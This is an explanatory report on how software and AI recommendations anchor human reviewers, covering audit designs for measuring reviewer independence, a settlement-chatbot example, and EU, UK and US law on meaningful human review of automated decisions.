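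A second human reviewer may do better. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked mammogram readings that came from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The study concealed the source in some cases, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of mistakes the AI made, not just distrust of machines. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

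### The other side's figure

In a trial or negotiation, the obvious source of a second number is the opponent. Lawyers have long debated whether a defendant should answer a plaintiff's demand with its own figure, and Bystranowski and colleagues list this among the questions on which experiments had given inconsistent answers. Some researchers argued that demanding an absurd sum backfires by damaging the plaintiff's credibility, but others found that awards moved toward even extreme demands. A defendant therefore can't count on jurors to dismiss an extreme demand on their own.

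The German law students who read about the fatal bottle attack moved toward the defence's figure at least as much as toward the prosecution's, which gives some support for answering a number with a counter-figure. But a counter-figure adds a second pull, and the two cancel only if they are equally strong. Suppose an adjuster would value a claim at $20,000, the software says $12,000 and the claimant demands $60,000. If the software's number alone moves her a quarter of the way, she values the claim at $18,000. If each number pulls her by a quarter of its distance from $20,000, she ends at $28,000, four times as far from her own judgment as with the software's number alone.

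A defendant or claimant who argues against a number without proposing another avoids this problem, though arguments can also overshoot.

### How an organisation can measure independence

Agreement rates are a weak measure of independence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An office can test parts of this ability with three kinds of audit.

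Independent estimates on a random sample of cases are the safest way to measure how far valuations shift toward the software's number. After an adjuster has valued a claim with the number in view, a colleague values the same claim without it, and neither knows which claims are in the sample. Suppose that over 200 claims the software's numbers average $12,000, the colleagues' valuations $16,000 and the adjusters' $13,000. The adjusters' average is then three quarters of the way from their colleagues' to the software's. If the differences between the paired valuations have a standard deviation of $5,000, the average difference is accurate to within about $700. Using a colleague avoids asking the adjuster for a first estimate, which could change how she works. The audit doesn't show whether anchoring, a workplace rule or sensible trust in the software caused the shift.

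The office could test whether adjusters check the facts by removing a fracture from the software's input in 100 files and counting how many adjusters notice. It should include unaltered files, since an adjuster who rejects everything would also catch every planted error. This audit detects automation bias better than anchoring, because an anchored adjuster may still notice the error.

Small random shifts in the number are the most direct way to measure its effect on payments. If the software randomly adds or subtracts $1,000 on claims worth about $20,000, the two groups see numbers $2,000 apart. With an anchoring index of 0.4, their average payments would differ by $800. If payments have a standard deviation of $5,000, the office would need roughly 600 claims in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over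 Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies such designs by what the experimenter randomises. Randomising claims within each adjuster's workload requires fewer adjusters, while assigning whole offices keeps what an adjuster learns from one number from affecting her next case. Repeated tests would also show whether reliance grows over months.

The more an audit reveals about live decisions, the more it can harm people. In the example, the audit would cost claimants with the lower number an average of $400 each. An insurer could avoid this by using only upward shifts and paying the difference itself. A court can't avoid harm by shifting in only one direction, because adding a month to a recommended sentence might keep someone in prison longer, and removing one could be unfair to victims or other defendants. Planted errors are acceptable in closed files, but in live files only if someone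 is certain to correct them before the decision takes effect.

Some audit designs avoid giving anyone a deliberately worse number. A court can hide the recommendation in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its risk scores, or choose at random between two equally defensible models, as the American university did with its applicants. Staff should know that audits take place, but not which cases are audited. The results should not become a target for individual adjusters, because someone who must show a low weight of advice can easily do so by altering good numbers.

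### A chatbot that proposes a settlement figure

Suppose Elena, who has whiplash and $5,000 in bills and lost wages, asks a chatbot what her claim is worth. She has probably never valued an injury, so if the chatbot asked for her own estimate first, her guess would draw on little knowledge and could itself become an anchor. An adjuster who asks the same question can draw on experience, so the chatbot should ask for the adjuster's estimate before its own number can influence it.

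If the user estimates first, the chatbot should not see that estimate before giving its own. In the doctors' trial, described in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, the estimate-first group pasted their answers into the model along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in 29 matching cases where the model went first. The model appears to have anchored on the doctors' answers. If the prompt includes "I think it's worth $20,000", the chatbot may return a figure close to that, and the adjuster will take it for confirmation. For the same reason, Elena should not mention the insurer's offer until the chatbot has given its figure.

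The order in which the chatbot presents information also matters. It could first list the facts it used and let Elena correct them, then show settlements in similar cases with links she can open, and only then give a range. It might say that such claims usually settle for about $10,000 to $14,000, that $5,000 of the settlement covers her bills and lost wages, and that the rest is for pain, which has no objectively correct value. It should also tell her that the range is a forecast of the final settlement, because she would lose money if she used it as her opening demand.

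Explanations in fluent prose should be short. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. According to the studies that *Annie, Are You Okay?* reviews, back-and-forth with an AI can improve people's use of its advice, but can also make them rely on it more when it is wrong. When Elena objects that $10,000 seems low and the chatbot agrees, she has learned something only if it can point to a fact or a case it had missed.

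## When does the law treat a human review as a real decision?

The test in most laws on automated decisions is whether the reviewer could change the computer's answer and really considered the case. Few laws test whether the reviewer would have chosen a different number without seeing the computer's answer, so a reviewer can meet many of these standards while still anchored to the computer's number. European case law comes closest to testing how much the number influenced the result, and an Arizona law on health insurance explicitly requires independent judgment.

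Suppose Judith is a doctor at a health insurer. A patient's own doctor has requested 30 days of rehabilitation for a broken hip, and the insurer's software recommends 20. Judith has full authority to change the number, but she spends four minutes on each case and accepts the software's figure 98 percent of the time. She approves 20 days. Whether the law treats that as her decision depends largely on where she works.

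### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2017, European data protection authorities took the view that a decision can fall under this rule even if a person has signed it. Their guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

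The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

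The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The calculation was plainly automated, so the remaining question was whether it affected her significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

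The court also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the judgment, Judith's signature may not be enough to make the decision hers. An acceptance rate of 98 percent looks close to "almost all cases", so the software's figure of 20 days could count as the decision. But the CJEU set no percentage, and it relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores rather than examining this itself (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that would have refused the same people without the score would show the same pattern of refusals.

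A reviewer can draw strongly on a number and still review it carefully. If the software is much more accurate than Judith, she should give its output a lot of weight, and the more accurate it is, the more likely that output is legally the decision. That result is defensible, because the patient then needs a way to challenge the software as well as Judith.

An automated decision can still be lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A decision based on health data requires either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. When an insurer relies on a contract or on consent, the patient can demand that a person intervene. But a colleague who reconsiders the case may also be anchored if the screen shows the software's figure of 20 days and Judith's approval.

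Criminal sentencing falls under a separate EU directive, which contains a similar restriction.

### An Austrian test of real authority

SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, but Austrian courts have applied the same reasoning within a single organisation, the public employment service. Its program estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. An adviser made the final assignment, and the score was meant to be a starting point for the adviser's assessment, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court. That makes the score an anchor. The court overturned an earlier ruling in the program's favour and ordered a new review in light of the SCHUFA judgment.

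In September 2025, a lower court cleared the program again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court relied on the advisers' training, their authority to depart from the score, and the personal interview before each assessment. The employment service also monitored how often advisers changed scores, so it could step in if they routinely accepted the scores. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no indication that these advisers did so, given their clear guidelines and the monitoring.

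The interview is the strongest part of this evidence because it could reveal debts, housing problems or motivation that the program did not consider. But the interview protects against anchoring only if the adviser forms a view before seeing the score. The guidelines and the advisers' authority show what advisers were allowed to do, but not what they would have decided without the program.

Judith has the authority but no interview. Her insurer would need to show that she was trained and someone monitored her decisions. The monitoring would be weak evidence of real oversight if it showed a 98 percent acceptance rate and nobody investigated.

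Uber was fined nearly €825 million in 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the fine was for the "complete absence of human intervention" when software deactivated drivers' accounts. Because that ground is the absence of any review, the fine does not show how substantial a review must be to count as real. Uber has appealed and, according to a Reuters report on Euronext, denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

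### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

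These duties are meant to make a good review possible, but they don't require an independent assessment of each case. If Judith's insurer trains her and warns her about automation bias, it could probably comply even though she accepts 98 percent of the numbers. Awareness is weak protection, since none of the warnings in Wilson and colleagues' experiment removed the anchoring effect. A reviewer who checks every document, and so avoids automation bias, can still be anchored.

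The Act comes closer to requiring independent human review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

As of December 2026, the oversight duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope.

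The list in Annex III includes systems that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case, which should cover a program that recommends sentences. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets healthcare benefits. For private health insurance, it mentions risk assessment and pricing but not treatment approval, so whether the duty covers Judith's software may depend on whether she works for a public body. The list doesn't mention valuing injury claims.

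### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what this means. The table applies the guidance's criteria to Judith.

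| What the reviewer should do or have | Judith's file |
|---|---|
| Review the decision in time to affect the outcome | Met, if she approves the figure before it takes effect |
| Have the ability, discretion and authority to change it | Met on paper, but doubtful if the insurer penalises changes |
| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Depends on her training |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | Doubtful in four minutes, unless the file is short |

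The ICO wants reviewers to meaningfully review every decision, so a careful look at one file in fifty would not make up for cursory reviews of the other 49. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

The guidance requires the reviewer to assess the recommendation, not just sign it, but doesn't require them to form a view before seeing the number. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. That manager can check the clocking-in times, but Judith has no record that shows the right number of days.

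Failing the test matters less than it used to, because UK law now permits most automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest them. But decisions that use health data remain restricted, so the test still matters for Judith's insurer.

The ICO's draft guidance dates from 31 March 2026. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says that the ICO expected to publish the final version later that year and must then write a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

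### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling concerns a risk score rather than a recommended sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge the scores because the formula was secret.

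In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen an algorithm's risk scores for the defendant. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also explain other factors that "independently support" the sentence. Any report containing the scores must come with written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minority defendants. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings on laypeople, the warnings changed people's estimates of risk but not their bail decisions.

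The *Loomis* test concerns the reasons for a sentence, not how the judge arrived at it. If the facts of a case could justify anything from four to eight years, a judge can give good reasons for six even if a number influenced her choice. The trial judge in *Loomis* said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may be right, but Englich's experiments show that judges can feel certain of a sentence that an irrelevant number has influenced.

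Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely on" them. Judges can apply this rule when writing an opinion, but it is difficult to follow when deciding, because a judge who considers a number may move toward it without meaning to. A judge with Judith's habits would meet the *Loomis* standard if, in her four minutes, she could list enough other reasons for the sentence. Her signature alone would not be enough, but she would not have to form an estimate without the number.

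### American laws on health coverage

Since 2024, several states have passed laws to keep software from denying medical care without a qualified person's judgment. The laws' wording differs in ways that matter for anchoring.

| State | In force since | Key words | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | "reviewing and considering" | A qualified clinician must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history |
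| Texas | September 2025 | "wholly or partly" | Software may not make any part of an adverse decision |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | "sole basis" | A denial must rest on something besides the software |
| Arizona | July 2026 | "independent medical judgment" | A medical director must review each denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Because the patient's doctor requested 30 days, approving 20 is a partial denial. Nebraska's test is the easiest for Judith to pass, since almost any use of the medical record gives her decision a second basis. Its wording resembles the promise in Allstate's 2010 settlement that staff would not have to settle claims "based solely on" the software's value. In California, she must consider the records herself, so the insurer would have to explain how she does that in four minutes.

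Texas's wording is the strictest if read literally. If Judith would have approved 26 days on her own but approved only 20 because of the software's number, the software arguably made part of the decision. A regulator might instead apply the ban only to software that issues a denial or fills in part of one.

Arizona's law requires a doctor to use her own judgment, which anchoring undermines. But an anchored doctor will usually believe she has used it, so her word alone can't show that she met the standard.

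These four laws don't cover injury settlements such as Elena's, and federal rules override most state regulation of private Medicare plans like those in the nH Predict lawsuit. Rijo notes that California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

### What a 98 percent acceptance rate proves

Judith's acceptance rate, like the agreement rate in Malaysia's courts, means little unless we know how often other doctors choose the same number without seeing the software's recommendation.

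Suppose colleagues review a random sample of her cases without the software and reach its exact figure in 95 percent of them. Seeing the number can then have brought Judith into agreement with it in only 3 to 5 percent of cases. If her colleagues match it in just 30 percent, it did so in 68 to 70 percent. In general, if *A* is the acceptance rate and *B* is the rate at which comparable reviewers match the number without seeing it, the share lies between

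A − B and 1 − B

as long as *A* is at least as large as *B*. The calculation treats her colleagues as a stand-in for what Judith would have decided alone, so it says more about an office than about one file.

Her review may have been real even if the share is large. She may have had 26 days in mind, noticed that the software had used a newer physiotherapy report, and adopted its figure for that reason. The law should treat this as a real decision, although her weight of advice is 1.

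A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers decide independently either. Suppose Judith would choose 30 days on her own, but she sees the software's recommendation of 20 and chooses 21. If she does this in every case, her acceptance rate is zero, but her weight of advice is 0.9, meaning that she moves 90% of the way from her own number to the software's. An insurer worried about its acceptance rate could tell its staff to make small changes like this.

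The four minutes she spent are better evidence of whether she checked the file, but only when compared with its length. Four minutes may be enough for a two-page request, but it allows only four seconds a page for 60 pages of medical records. The insurer's logs could show which pages she opened.

The best record of Judith's independence in a particular case is a figure she entered before the software's number appeared, along with the time of each step and her reasons for any later change. Her reasons carry more weight if they mention a fact the software lacked. The insurer's targets, bonus rules and disciplinary files would show whether she had real authority to change the number. Independence audits could add evidence from many cases.

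### Who has to prove it?

The insurer holds nearly all these records, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the insurer or the patient must prove how the decision was made. Courts applying the GDPR to credit scores have taken different approaches.

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Germany, presumes that when a company pays for a credit agency's scores, they decisively influence its decisions, unless the business side shows otherwise. Paying for a score only proves that the company finds it useful, but the presumption gives businesses a reason to keep evidence of independent review. If courts extended it to claims software, an insurer that buys recommended numbers from a vendor would need such evidence too.

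Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires more specific findings about the individual case. A man wanted a credit agency to explain how it had scored him. A mail-order company had requested his score in 2019, and a lower court thought it was enough that such scores were generally a decisive factor for the agency's clients. The higher court overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular automated decision about him, or what effect it had.

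Under that approach, a 98 percent acceptance rate across Judith's cases would not settle whether the software decided this patient's 20 days. The patient would still have to show that the number decisively influenced the decision in her own case. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, but in Austria this right applies only once it is established that the decision was automated. So the patient may need evidence of the software's influence before she can demand the explanation that would help her prove it.
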